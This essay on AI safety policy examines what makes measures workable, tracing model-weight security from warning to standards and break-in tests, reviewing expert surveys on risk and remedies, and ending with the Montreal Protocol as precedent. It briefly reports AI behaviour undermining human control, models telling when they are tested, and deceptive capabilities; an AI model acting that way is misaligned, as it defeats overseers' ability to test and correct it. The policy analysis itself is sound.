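# From expert agreement on AI danger to workable safety measures: what makes a measure concrete and feasible

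## What separates a warning about AI from a measure someone can carry out?

AI safety policy is the set of actions that companies and governments take, or consider taking, to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, counts a model as frontier if it was at least as capable as the best in existence when it was built, so the group changes from year to year. The best-known families are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini.

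Many AI researchers think AI could cause a catastrophe. In May 2024, twenty-five of them, including Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, published a joint warning in the journal *Science* with recommendations for governments. One co-author, Philip Torr, said in the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* that it was time to go "from vague proposals to concrete commitments". This is hard because people can agree entirely about the danger without agreeing on who should act, on which models, by what date, or how others could check that they had.

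Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large harm, such as more than a million deaths. Writers set different thresholds, and some set none. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a pandemic caused by an AI-designed bioweapon, but no numerical threshold. A measure is any action by a company, a government or several states that is meant to lower a risk. A safeguard is one kind of measure, a technical protection on a model or its surroundings. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a company post from November 2026, describes several kinds of safeguard, including sandboxing (running a model in an isolated computing environment) and monitoring.

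A commitment is a public promise to carry out a measure, whether or not it is legally binding. Several AI companies have gathered their promises about catastrophic risk into safety frameworks, which are published policies on how each company identifies, measures and limits that risk. A technical standard is a written specification that someone can check a product or process against, as an inspector checks a building's wiring against an electrical code.

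Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who copies them can run the model. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep their weights closed, partly because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, a closed model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

### One warning, followed down to a test

The security of those closed weights makes a convenient example, because people have worked on every stage between the worry and the test.

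A workable measure begins with a specific claim about how harm could occur, such as that thieves could misuse stolen model weights. According to *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on frontier AI regulation, weights can let malicious actors bypass a model's protections and exploit its capabilities at a fraction of the training cost. Many safeguards are in the weights, so a thief could remove them and, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns, redistribute an unconstrained version at scale. The thief would also have no reputation or customers to lose. These are arguments about what a thief could do, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no known case of confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025. But they describe a route to harm, whereas a general fear of powerful AI leaves undecided what a measure should prevent.

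A warning alone is compatible with any response, including none. The second step is to recommend that someone protect the model's weights. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", published in *Science*, calls for governments to be ready to require security robust to state-level hackers for exceptionally capable future systems. This specifies the kind of action needed and how strong the protection must be, since keeping out a foreign intelligence service is much harder than keeping out a criminal gang. But it doesn't specify who must protect the weights, and "exceptionally capable" could describe last year's models or next decade's.

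A company's promise specifies who will act, a detail missing from a general warning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers have committed to securing their model weights against cybercrime syndicates and insider threats, while others have made no public security commitment at all. Outsiders can hold a company to the text of its commitment. That text needs close reading because it may well promise less than the recommendation that came before it. For example, a commitment to guard against criminals and insiders doesn't cover state-level hackers. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, reports that Anthropic itself described sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who use previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. The meaning of "insider" can also be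 unclear. It certainly includes an employee, but less obviously an engineer at the cloud company whose machines hold the weights.

At this point each company still decides what "secure" means. The fourth step, a technical standard, replaces the word with a list of protections. In 2024, RAND argued that developers and policymakers needed a shared language with the same technical definitions, and it proposed a scale of security levels. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank IAPS, points out that governments could write a standard into purchasing and export rules, and that companies could use it to show insurers and investors how secure they are.

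Security measures for AI data centres are still being worked out. In July 2026, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) published *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a first draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with comments due in late September. It analyses threats and gaps but gives only basic recommendations. NIST's (2026) agenda for a workshop that same month lists separate presentations in one session on a RAND standard, a stricter standard aimed at state attackers, and a government framework. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found a more basic gap in older data-centre standards, which do not define model weights as critical data. A company could therefore meet such a standard in full without giving its weights special protection.

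Even a complete list of measures does not oblige anyone to carry them out. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which extends RAND's scale from model weights to research know-how, describes its framework as "descriptive rather than prescriptive". An organisation can use it to work out what protection it would need against a given attacker, if it wanted that protection or others expected it.

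The fifth step is to name a team and set a date, because otherwise nobody in the company has to act on the standard. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), describes a dedicated team that continuously monitors who has access to each part of the model infrastructure and how they use it. The team looks for anomalies and for access it can remove. This is a lot of work, because building a model takes many groups of people, and many of them end up with access to the weights. A date is needed because some protections take a long time to put in place. A company can require security keys at login fairly quickly, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would likely take years. A company that waits to begin until a dangerous model exists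 will be late.

All the evidence so far comes from the company. The last step is for an outsider to try to break into its systems and report the result. In September 2026, three researchers at Hacktron, a small security firm in India, did roughly this to OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). They said they had reached OpenAI's internal code repository and then reported the vulnerabilities to the company, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026).

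No one could have learned that from reading a safety framework, but the finding is limited because reaching a code repository is not the same as copying the weights. Break-in tests can prove that a security hole exists, but a failed attempt shows only that this team did not find one in the time it had. The results also depend on how much access the outsiders get. In December 2026, press reports described outside reviews that judged OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. According to Faisal, Anthropic replied that the reviewers had worked without access to its internal systems.

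In practice, the steps do not come in this order. Google DeepMind described its access team more than a year before NIST published its draft, and Hacktron did not wait for a standard. The order is mainly useful for finding what is missing. Someone who insists that "AI companies must secure their models" has only reached step two.

### Six tests of a workable measure

The example suggests some questions to ask about any proposed measure. The working list below draws on several sources and is not an established doctrine.

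1. The measure is specific: it names who must do what, to which models, and by when.
2. Someone can measure its trigger, meaning the condition that makes the action due.
3. The technique it relies on exists.
4. Outsiders can check whether the responsible party carried it out.
5. Those who must act can bear the cost, including the cost of acting when a rival does not.
6. The public and governments will accept it.

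The second test hardly matters for model weights if a company protects all of them all the time, but it is central to other proposals. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress," published in *Science*, calls for policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones and relax if progress slows. Such policies work well only if those capabilities are measured accurately.

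The tests draw most on the work of Guha and colleagues, a group of mainly Stanford lawyers and computer scientists. They examined four common proposals for regulating AI in the United States: requiring developers to disclose information to the public, register their models with the government, obtain licenses, and have their systems audited. They complained that lawyers propose rules that may be technically impossible, while computer scientists propose solutions that may be infeasible or illegal. In response, they set out two kinds of feasibility.

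A proposal is technically feasible when the engineering solutions it needs are available and agreed on. Sometimes the technology may not exist. Many people want AI companies to watermark their output with a hidden signature that identifies it as machine-made, but experts dispute whether anyone can do this reliably for text. In other cases the technology exists but people disagree about what it should achieve, as with "fairness", which has several conflicting mathematical definitions. A method can also work but damage something else of value. According to the paper, a rule that every AI system must explain its predictions had all three problems, because the methods struggled with modern systems, experts disagreed about them, and they could make a model less accurate.

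Institutional feasibility is the executive branch's capacity to develop and implement a rule. Guha and colleagues judged in 2024 that no US agency was well placed or well resourced to audit AI systems, and noted that fewer than one in a hundred new AI PhDs had entered public service in 2022. Private auditors could do the job instead, but they may not be independent. The third test in the list above is close to what Guha and colleagues call technical feasibility, and the fourth addresses their concern about auditors.

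They deliberately left politics out and called this an important caveat. The fifth and sixth tests include it. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) says good AI policy depends on political climate, constituent interests, market incentives and government capacity, though its main subject is how a leading AI research conference could help scientists reach agreement. A Hoover Institution paper is more pessimistic. It separates rules on how people use AI from rules on how companies develop it, and argues that rules on development face structural obstacles, including a verification problem and a self-interest problem. It says people point to the apparent feasibility of rules on use to make rules on development look easier than they are. This warning is fair, and it is a reason to apply the tests to individual measures rather than to "AI regulation" as a whole.

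The tests can also conflict, because a measure specific enough to pass the first may lose the support it needs to pass the sixth. Guha and colleagues observe that the more concrete a proposed regulation is, the more it exposes conflicts between the things people want from it. Nearly everyone can support "secure AI", but fewer will support restrictions on where researchers may travel and whom they may talk to, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list among the measures for the highest levels of protection.

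### Feasible and effective are different things

A measure can pass all six tests and still reduce the risk very little. Guha and colleagues ask separately whether compliance is feasible at all and whether it would have a reasonable chance of materially reducing the harm at a feasible cost.

Guha and colleagues give an example involving bioweapons. In a 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students without scientific training spent an hour with chatbots, which suggested four potential pandemic pathogens and explained how someone might obtain them. Calls to restrict large language models followed. Guha and colleagues then browsed Wikipedia and found substantially similar pointers. If they were right, a restriction would have barely hindered a would-be attacker, even if every developer had complied. Models have improved enormously since, so the comparison with Wikipedia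 is out of date, but it still matters how much harder a measure makes things for an attacker.

How much risk a company removes by protecting its model's weights depends on how much of the risk comes from their theft. Suppose, with invented numbers, that theft of one company's weights accounts for 10 percent of the risk of AI-assisted cyberattack, and that new protections would stop 90 percent of thefts. The protections then remove 9 percent of the risk (0.1 × 0.9). If a model with similar abilities becomes free to download, attackers have less reason to steal, and the share of the risk that comes from theft might fall to 2 percent. The same protections, installed and checked just as well, would then remove only 1.8 percent.

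Anthropic claimed in September 2026 that GLM-5.3, a popular open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, had weak safeguards and hacking abilities in the same class as Anthropic's own Mythos model (Ahmed, 2026, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*). The claim calls for some caution because Anthropic competes with Zhipu AI. If the claim is correct, guarding the weights of Mythos does less to prevent hacking than it would have done a year earlier, because attackers could use GLM-5.3 instead. Guarding weights could still matter for a company's strongest unreleased models, which may have no free equivalent, so theft could account for a large share of the risk from them.

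A company could secure its model weights perfectly and still lose much of what a rival would need to build a similar model, because know-how can leak too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Those improvements are stored in code, documents and people's heads, and they can leak through a conference talk or a casual conversation.

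It is still unclear how much weight governments should give feasibility when they choose between measures. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy paper, OpenAI argues for establishing the safeguards that have consensus today and strengthening them as capabilities grow, rather than delaying good safeguards in pursuit of perfect ones. This is a sensible way to begin if the safeguards are in fact strengthened later. However, OpenAI would have to comply with these rules, so it has an obvious interest in initial rules that are easy to meet.

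## What do experts agree on, about the danger and about the remedies?

Following OpenAI's advice to begin with the safeguards that have consensus requires knowing which safeguards those are. The handful of joint statements, reports and surveys that advocates often cite as proof of expert agreement were produced for quite different purposes, and few were meant to choose safeguards.

### What the consensus documents are for

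The best-known expression of agreement is a one-sentence statement from May 2023, signed by hundreds of scientists and other prominent figures in AI. It said that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Signatories didn't have to agree on how likely extinction was or what to do about it. Someone who put the risk at 1 percent and wanted more research grants could sign, and so could someone who put it at 50 percent and wanted a ban. This probably helped the organisers collect so many names, but it makes the statement poor evidence for any particular measure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a pact between states, nevertheless cites the signatures to support its claim of a "broad consensus in the field" about catastrophic risk.

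The 2024 paper in *Science* went much further by calling for specific policies. It shows that some eminent researchers can agree on a programme, but not how many of their colleagues would have signed it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* exists because governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, wanted a shared evidence base. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists alive, chairs it. More than thirty people wrote it, and more than thirty countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, which gave only technical feedback. The report makes no policy recommendations and, according to its disclaimer, does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any contributor or any government. Citing it as proof that the world's experts want a certain law is therefore a misuse of the report.

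The writers offer policymakers help with what they call the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. A government that acts early may lock in measures that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The writers set out what researchers know and leave governments to decide when to act.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) had a narrower task in the Singapore Consensus, which sets priorities for research on AI safety. It grew out of a meeting that Singapore organised in May 2026. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, among them staff of competing AI companies and of government safety institutes. They call it a scientific consensus on technical research priorities, "not a policy document". (A companion report deals with AI agents, systems that can act on their own.)

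The contributors' research priorities include tests that remain valid when a model can tell it is being tested, practical thresholds for unacceptable biological risk, and clear red lines for loss of control. A rule that depended on any of these today would rely on unfinished work. They judge that methods in other areas are ready. On preventing AI-made images of child abuse, for example, they say the science is comparatively mature and the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards. They also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them.

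The Singapore Consensus also gives a reason why rivals could agree so readily. It argues that sharing safety research benefits everyone at "little to no competitive cost". The same companies might find it much harder to agree on a measure that made one of them lose its lead.

### How large is the danger?

A government with a limited budget also needs to know which risks are largest. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts this question in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, using the Delphi method. The experts in a Delphi study answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds they see the others' answers and reasons, and may revise their own. The procedure is meant to remove disagreements that come from misread definitions and to stop high-status people from swaying the rest.

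The panel came from 37 countries. Members needed two years' experience in a relevant job or at least three substantive research contributions. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Each person rated only the risks they claimed to know about, out of 24 from an existing catalogue that ranged from discrimination to AI-assisted weapons.

For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was in the five years to September 2030. An expert who gave 60 points to "substantial" harm, 30 to "severe" and 10 to "catastrophic" would be estimating a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. The published figures are averages of these answers. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or an intangible harm on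 the same scale, such as the global collapse of democracy.

The experts estimated the chance of catastrophe from each of 24 risks under two scenarios. In the first, "business as usual", organisations and governments keep up their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe in this scenario. In the second, "pragmatic mitigations", organisations and governments make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The estimates fell for every risk, but none fell below 5 percent and five stayed above 10 percent. Those five were dangerous capabilities (12 percent), weapons and cyberattacks (12 percent), environmental harm (12 percent), power centralisation (11 percent), and inequality and unemployment (11 percent).

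| Risk | Panel members claiming expertise | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems with abilities such as deception, hacking or weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or the system's own conduct. "Competitive dynamics" means companies or states racing each other and releasing unsafe systems as a result.

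These are high numbers. Saeri and colleagues point out that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. But their bar for catastrophe is lower than the word suggests, since it includes a $100 billion loss as well as human extinction. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it when experts in a pilot test pointed out that some harms already cost more than that each year. In forecasting tournaments that set the bar at 800 million deaths, participants put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 percent. The two sets of estimates are compatible because they describe very different events.

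A reader also cannot combine the risks as if they were independent, because they overlap. A terrorist who used AI to make a bioweapon, for example, could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁸), but the panel never made that estimate.

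The experts' estimates may also be too high. The experts specialise in AI risk and have no track record as forecasters, and the researchers cite evidence that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The researchers compared the experts' average estimates with figures from forecasting platforms and found them broadly consistent "within an order of magnitude". That is a loose match, since a true figure of 2 percent would be within an order of magnitude of 12 percent.

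The drop between the two scenarios is the most interesting result for anyone choosing a measure. The estimate for dangerous capabilities falls by nearly half and the one for competitive dynamics by more than half. But Saeri and colleagues did not tell the experts what the pragmatic mitigations were. They kept the description to one sentence because they feared that a more specific one would anchor the answers, and they accept that different experts may have imagined different packages of policies. One might have pictured mandatory audits and another a few more safety staff, so the average of their answers does not measure the effect of any particular policy.

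The researchers also did not ask which measures would work, what they would cost or whether anyone could carry them out. They list this among the study's limitations and say it leaves "untouched" how tractable each risk is. Their conclusion nonetheless calls for regulation, liability, mandatory insurance and transparency, which may be good ideas but which the panel did not rate.

The drop in the estimate for competitive dynamics, to 7 percent in the second scenario, deserves particular suspicion. Racing is dangerous because it discourages companies from taking precautions that their rivals skip. The second scenario assumes that organisations and governments take sensible precautions, which assumes away much of the problem, so a lower estimate is unsurprising.

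The makeup of the panel also affects how far these results can be generalized. The researchers recruited people through invitations, referrals, professional networks and a public self-nomination form, and they warn that those who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than other experts. About four in five came from Europe or North America, and only nine worked at frontier AI companies. People rated only the risks in their own field. The 12 percent figure for environmental harm came from 34 people who claimed expertise in it, and the 12 percent figure for dangerous capabilities came from a different, larger group, so the matching figures are not good evidence that the two dangers are equally large.

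Everyone on the panel was asked which three risks worried them most. Their answers varied too much to give a government one clear risk to start with. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by only 26.8 percent of the panel, followed by power centralisation with 23.5 percent and disinformation with 22.1 percent. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these worries but twentieth by severity.

The panel agreed more on who should act. For nearly all the risks, it held the developers of general-purpose AI, along with governments, regulators and standards bodies, highly or primarily responsible. It judged users and the wider public to be the most exposed. One panellist disagreed about responsibility, comparing AI to a knife and arguing that the person who misuses it should bear more of the blame than the maker. Another wanted to hold cloud companies responsible, because many small developers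 switch on the cloud provider's bias detection and trust that it works. Saeri and colleagues think more data would not settle such disputes, because they depend on values. The panel's agreement helps establish who must act, which is the first test of a workable measure, but leaves open what they must do.

### Which remedies do experts favour?

Two surveys asked about remedies directly. The earlier one, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), asked 92 specialists in spring 2023 what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should do. The 51 who replied, about half of them from such companies, rated 50 practices from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

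On average, 85.2 percent of them supported each practice, and only 4.5 percent of all ratings were disagreements. Support reached 98 percent for several practices, including pre-release risk assessments, tests for dangerous capabilities, third-party audits, and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

Schuett and colleagues suspected that agreement would have been lower if each item had specified exactly how to carry out the practice. They called the abstract wording "a feature, not a bug", because others could take the popular practices and make them concrete. That is a reasonable plan, but it means the survey didn't measure agreement on the details, which are the difficult part. A company could sincerely support an "audit" that meant a week of typing questions into a chatbot, but refuse one that meant months of access to its internal systems and records.

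Even in this friendly survey, support was lower for practices that would make a company answer to someone else. Telling rival labs before releasing a powerful model was the least popular item, averaging 0.4. Letting labs scrutinise one another scored 0.7 and notifying a government before release 0.9, whereas risk assessments scored 1.9. Company staff were more positive than academics about the list as a whole, but they gave notifying a government only 0.5, against 1.5 from academics. They were also less supportive of pausing development after finding a dangerous capability, at 1.4 against 1.9 for everyone else. With so few respondents, neither of these two gaps was statistically significant, so they are at most a hint that people in the industry prefer safety practices that their own company controls.

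A year later, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed experts on whether specific measures would reduce harm and were technically feasible. Of the 303 experts invited, 76 completed the survey. They rated 27 measures against four kinds of harm that the European Union's AI Act mentions: disruption of critical sectors such as power or communications; damage to democratic processes; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; and discrimination.

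Three measures stood out, both in the ratings and when the experts picked the ten measures they thought would work best together:

- **Incident reporting.** Companies tell governments and other relevant bodies about harms, near misses and security threats. Depending on the kind of harm, between 70 and 91 percent agreed that this would reduce it. Several experts compared it to the reporting system in aviation, though one worried that the recipients could drown in information.
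- **Risk assessment before release.** Agreement ran from 70 to 86 percent. The main worry was that a company assessing its own product has a reason to find it safe.
- **Third-party audits before release.** Agreement ran from 62 to 87 percent, and almost two-thirds of the experts put audits in their top ten. They also noted that auditors had no standard methods and might not be independent.

All three give people information about a model, which makes the model safer only if someone acts on it. Providing information may be part of their appeal, because experts who disagree about which danger is greatest can all use it. But experts had mixed opinions on advanced information security, which includes protecting model weights. This makes sense given the questions, because preventing theft does little to reduce discrimination. The four harms did not include loss of human control over AI, so the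 survey can't be read as a ranking of remedies for the danger described in the 2023 statement.

The researchers counted at least 91 percent of the experts as considering each of the 27 measures technically feasible. This result sounds the most encouraging, but it does not settle whether the techniques exist. Experts could mark a measure "not feasible" if they thought the science was too immature for anyone to carry it out robustly. The researchers counted everyone who did not do so as thinking the measure feasible, which would have included anyone who had never considered the matter.

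The written comments expressed more doubt, though only 24 people commented on feasibility and they may not represent the rest. Several thought unlearning (removing a specific dangerous ability from a trained model) was too new and not robust enough. They had similar doubts about assessing a model's risks before training it, because nobody can forecast its abilities well. Yet only 8 percent had marked unlearning as infeasible. Either the commenters were unusually sceptical, or many people left the box blank without meaning to endorse the technique.

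Uuk and colleagues also told the experts to assume that the law would require each measure, that companies would carry it out well, and that a capable regulator would supervise them. This was meant to make the experts judge the measure itself rather than the difficulty of implementing it. That is a sensible way to compare 27 measures, but the difficulties it sets aside largely determine whether a measure is workable. Guha and colleagues, for instance, judged in the same year that no US agency was well placed to audit AI systems. An expert who agreed with them could still rate audits as effective and feasible in this survey, because the instructions were to assume a capable regulator. Several participants complained that their answers depended on some very big "ifs".

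The survey also left out cost, and few of the people who would have to pay it took part. People from industry made up 17.2 percent of those invited but only 7.9 percent (six people) of those who answered. The researchers acknowledge that they may have missed practical objections as a result. They also caution that an expert who thinks a measure would reduce a risk does not necessarily want it adopted. They nevertheless recommend that regulation mandate independent audits and robust reporting.

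The two surveys support a shortlist of measures. Pre-release risk assessments and outside audits did well in both, although the questions differed and the respondents were largely of different kinds. People who want to make a measure concrete could reasonably start with those two and with incident reporting, but they would still have to decide what an audit includes, who pays for it and what happens when a model fails.

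### Do experts agree at all?

Some researchers think talk of consensus is misleading, and experts do disagree widely about the danger. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, notes that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 percent, while Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, puts it at effectively zero.

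Field surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and found that their answers about AI risk depended heavily on the wording of the question. In the survey, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth of the group must have agreed with both statements, since a person can think that engineers should take a danger seriously and also that newspapers exaggerate it. An advocate could truthfully quote either figure alone and leave a very different impression.

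The answers fell into two clusters. Some people saw AI as a tool that its users can control and, if necessary, switch off. Others expected advanced AI to develop its own drives, including self-preservation. Field found that the first group knew less about the theory of AI safety. Among all respondents, 63 percent had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Field suggests that better communication should start there. But people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it, so the worry may come before the knowledge. The most concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with practical machine learning, so a sceptic could argue that a lack of practical knowledge explains their concern. Only about ten of the 111 respondents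 were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship.

The Delphi panel, which met in 2025, was split in the same way. Some members thought it implausible that AI with current designs would pursue goals of its own, while others thought it unlikely but potentially "rapidly catastrophic". In July 2026, the Singapore Consensus reported that AI behaviour that undermines human control had become a major challenge for safety testing in practice. This newer evidence weakens the claim that AI is only a tool, but it does not show that a catastrophe is likely.

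The most widely quoted numbers come from a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group that polls authors at leading AI conferences. In it, 1,321 respondents gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers. Asked a related question, 38 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms humans at everything. The proposal for an international agreement cites that figure as a sign of consensus, although most respondents gave a lower chance.

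Answers to these questions depend heavily on who is asked. Before the public event at Harvard, the researchers who ran it asked the audience a version of the extinction question. The mean answer was 50.5 percent, about three times the mean among AI researchers. The organizers thought much of the gap probably came from who chose to attend. Selection bias also affects more expert groups. In a discussion of a *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, one commenter observed that people who think powerful AI is far away have little reason to become AI safety leaders.

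Critics have said similar things about the AI Impacts survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, one researcher who ignored the survey's invitation said that such surveys tend to attract junior people and those keen to make their voices heard. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected more basically, in the same article, that most respondents probably don't carry out a careful risk analysis before they answer. It is easy to produce a number without one. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the extinction question to 241 AI models, and they too gave probabilities. Katja Grace, who has led the AI Impacts survey four times, replied to critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate how robust the method is. She accepted that her terse write-up of the 2022 survey may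 have contributed.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) suspected that a few powerful voices dominated the public debate, so they surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries for *What are AI researchers worried about?* They asked what worried the researchers most about AI, rather than how likely they thought extinction was. Karanam, a member of the team, describes the answers as "a very different story" from the headlines about existential threats.

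This is good evidence that extinction isn't most AI researchers' main worry. It is weaker evidence that they dismiss it, because a person can worry most about misinformation and still put the chance of extinction at 5 percent. The answers are also getting old. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) points out that the team collected them in summer 2024, before reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem in steps before they answer.

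Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, go further and reject the numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that researchers have no consensus on existential risk, and that putting a figure on a guess makes speculation look like measurement. Governments have to set priorities, and they don't worry much about an alien invasion, although nobody can rule one out. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of many fires, but there are no records of past AI takeovers. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal explains why current data doesn't solve this problem. A trend line drawn through the few deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a tiny risk of extinction, but it would describe current technology rather than the future systems people are worried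 about.

*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) defends giving probabilities. Hickman discloses that she works for Metaculus, a forecasting platform, so she has a stake in the answer. According to a summary of the paper, one of her reasons is accountability, since others can later check who was right if people state their beliefs as numbers. This works well for forecasts about the next few years, but not for extinction, which would leave no one to check. In 2030 people will be able to compare the Delphi panel's estimates with what happened, though a single five-year period won't be enough to tell whether 12 percent was a better estimate than 2 percent.

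Narayanan and Kapoor are right that these probabilities are too unreliable to justify a policy on their own. But that doesn't show the danger is small, because we can't know that a risk is negligible if nobody can estimate it. People who reject the estimates can evidently still work with people who accept them. Kapoor was in the writing group of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and Narayanan and Dietterich were among its senior advisers.

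How much the dispute matters depends on what the measure costs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a measure would remove a tenth of the risk of a disaster costing $1 trillion. Someone who puts the chance of that disaster at 10 percent should be willing to spend up to $10 billion on the measure, while someone who puts it at 0.1 percent should spend at most $100 million. Both would approve the measure if it were an incident-reporting scheme costing $50 million, but only the first would approve it if it were a delay in releasing new models that cost $5 billion.

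## How did other fields get from a scientific warning to a working rule?

Governments can make a rule before experts agree on how large a danger is. In 1975 biologists could not say whether splicing genes was dangerous, yet the US government issued detailed safety rules sixteen months later. Climate scientists reached a much stronger consensus, but countries have cut emissions slowly and unevenly. Much of the difference came from what each rule demanded, who had to obey it and what alternatives they had. The ozone treaty, a third case, is the most successful of the three.

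### Ozone: eight substances and a timetable

In 1974 the chemists Molina and Rowland warned in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes* that chlorine from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, where it shields life from ultraviolet light. CFCs were industrial gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and air conditioners.

The United States responded by banning CFCs in spray cans, and manufacturers switched to substitutes such as butane. But other countries kept using CFCs and world production kept growing, as Time magazine later reported. In 1985 researchers announced a "hole" in the ozone layer over Antarctica, where some areas at times lost up to half their ozone. In 1987, thirteen years after the first warning, 24 nations agreed in Montreal to cut back on CFCs.

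The original text of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1990) lists eight substances, five CFCs and three halons (gases used to put out fires). It gives each substance a rating for how much ozone the substance destroys compared with a standard CFC. A government multiplies the tonnes of each substance by its rating, then adds up the results separately for CFCs and halons. A country that made 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11 (rated 1.0) and 500 tonnes of CFC-115 (rated 0.6) would report 1,300. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, so officials could measure it at factories and borders without tracking leaks from millions of refrigerators.

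The Montreal Protocol required countries to hold CFCs at their 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut them to 80 percent of that level from July 1993 and 50 percent from July 1998. Developing countries that used very little could wait ten years longer. The treaty would take effect only once at least eleven members, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so no country had to make the cuts while most of the market stayed out.

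Countries that stayed out also faced a penalty, because members had to ban imports of the listed substances from them within a year. The 1987 text was much vaguer about penalties for members that broke the rules. It required members to work out a procedure at their first meeting, and it relied on governments to report their own figures every year. It promised poorer countries help with money and technology but didn't set up a fund. Members added a financial mechanism later.

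Those weaknesses mattered less because the treaty was easy to strengthen. Expert panels had to review the evidence at least every four years, starting in 1990. If members could not agree unanimously on deeper cuts, a two-thirds majority representing at least half of consumption could impose them on everyone, usually within six months. Under the current text, *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, developed countries' CFC limit fell to zero in 1996, with exceptions for essential uses. Falkner (2005) calls the original agreement a partial and in many ways unsatisfactory solution, and gives credit to later developments.

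It also helped that DuPont, the largest CFC producer, changed sides. According to Smith (1998), it led industry opposition from 1975 to 1986, then lobbied for a binding agreement. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that CFCs were becoming less profitable and that regulation offered DuPont and a few other producers a better market in alternatives. They also cite the ozone hole and the threat of US regulation as reasons for the change.

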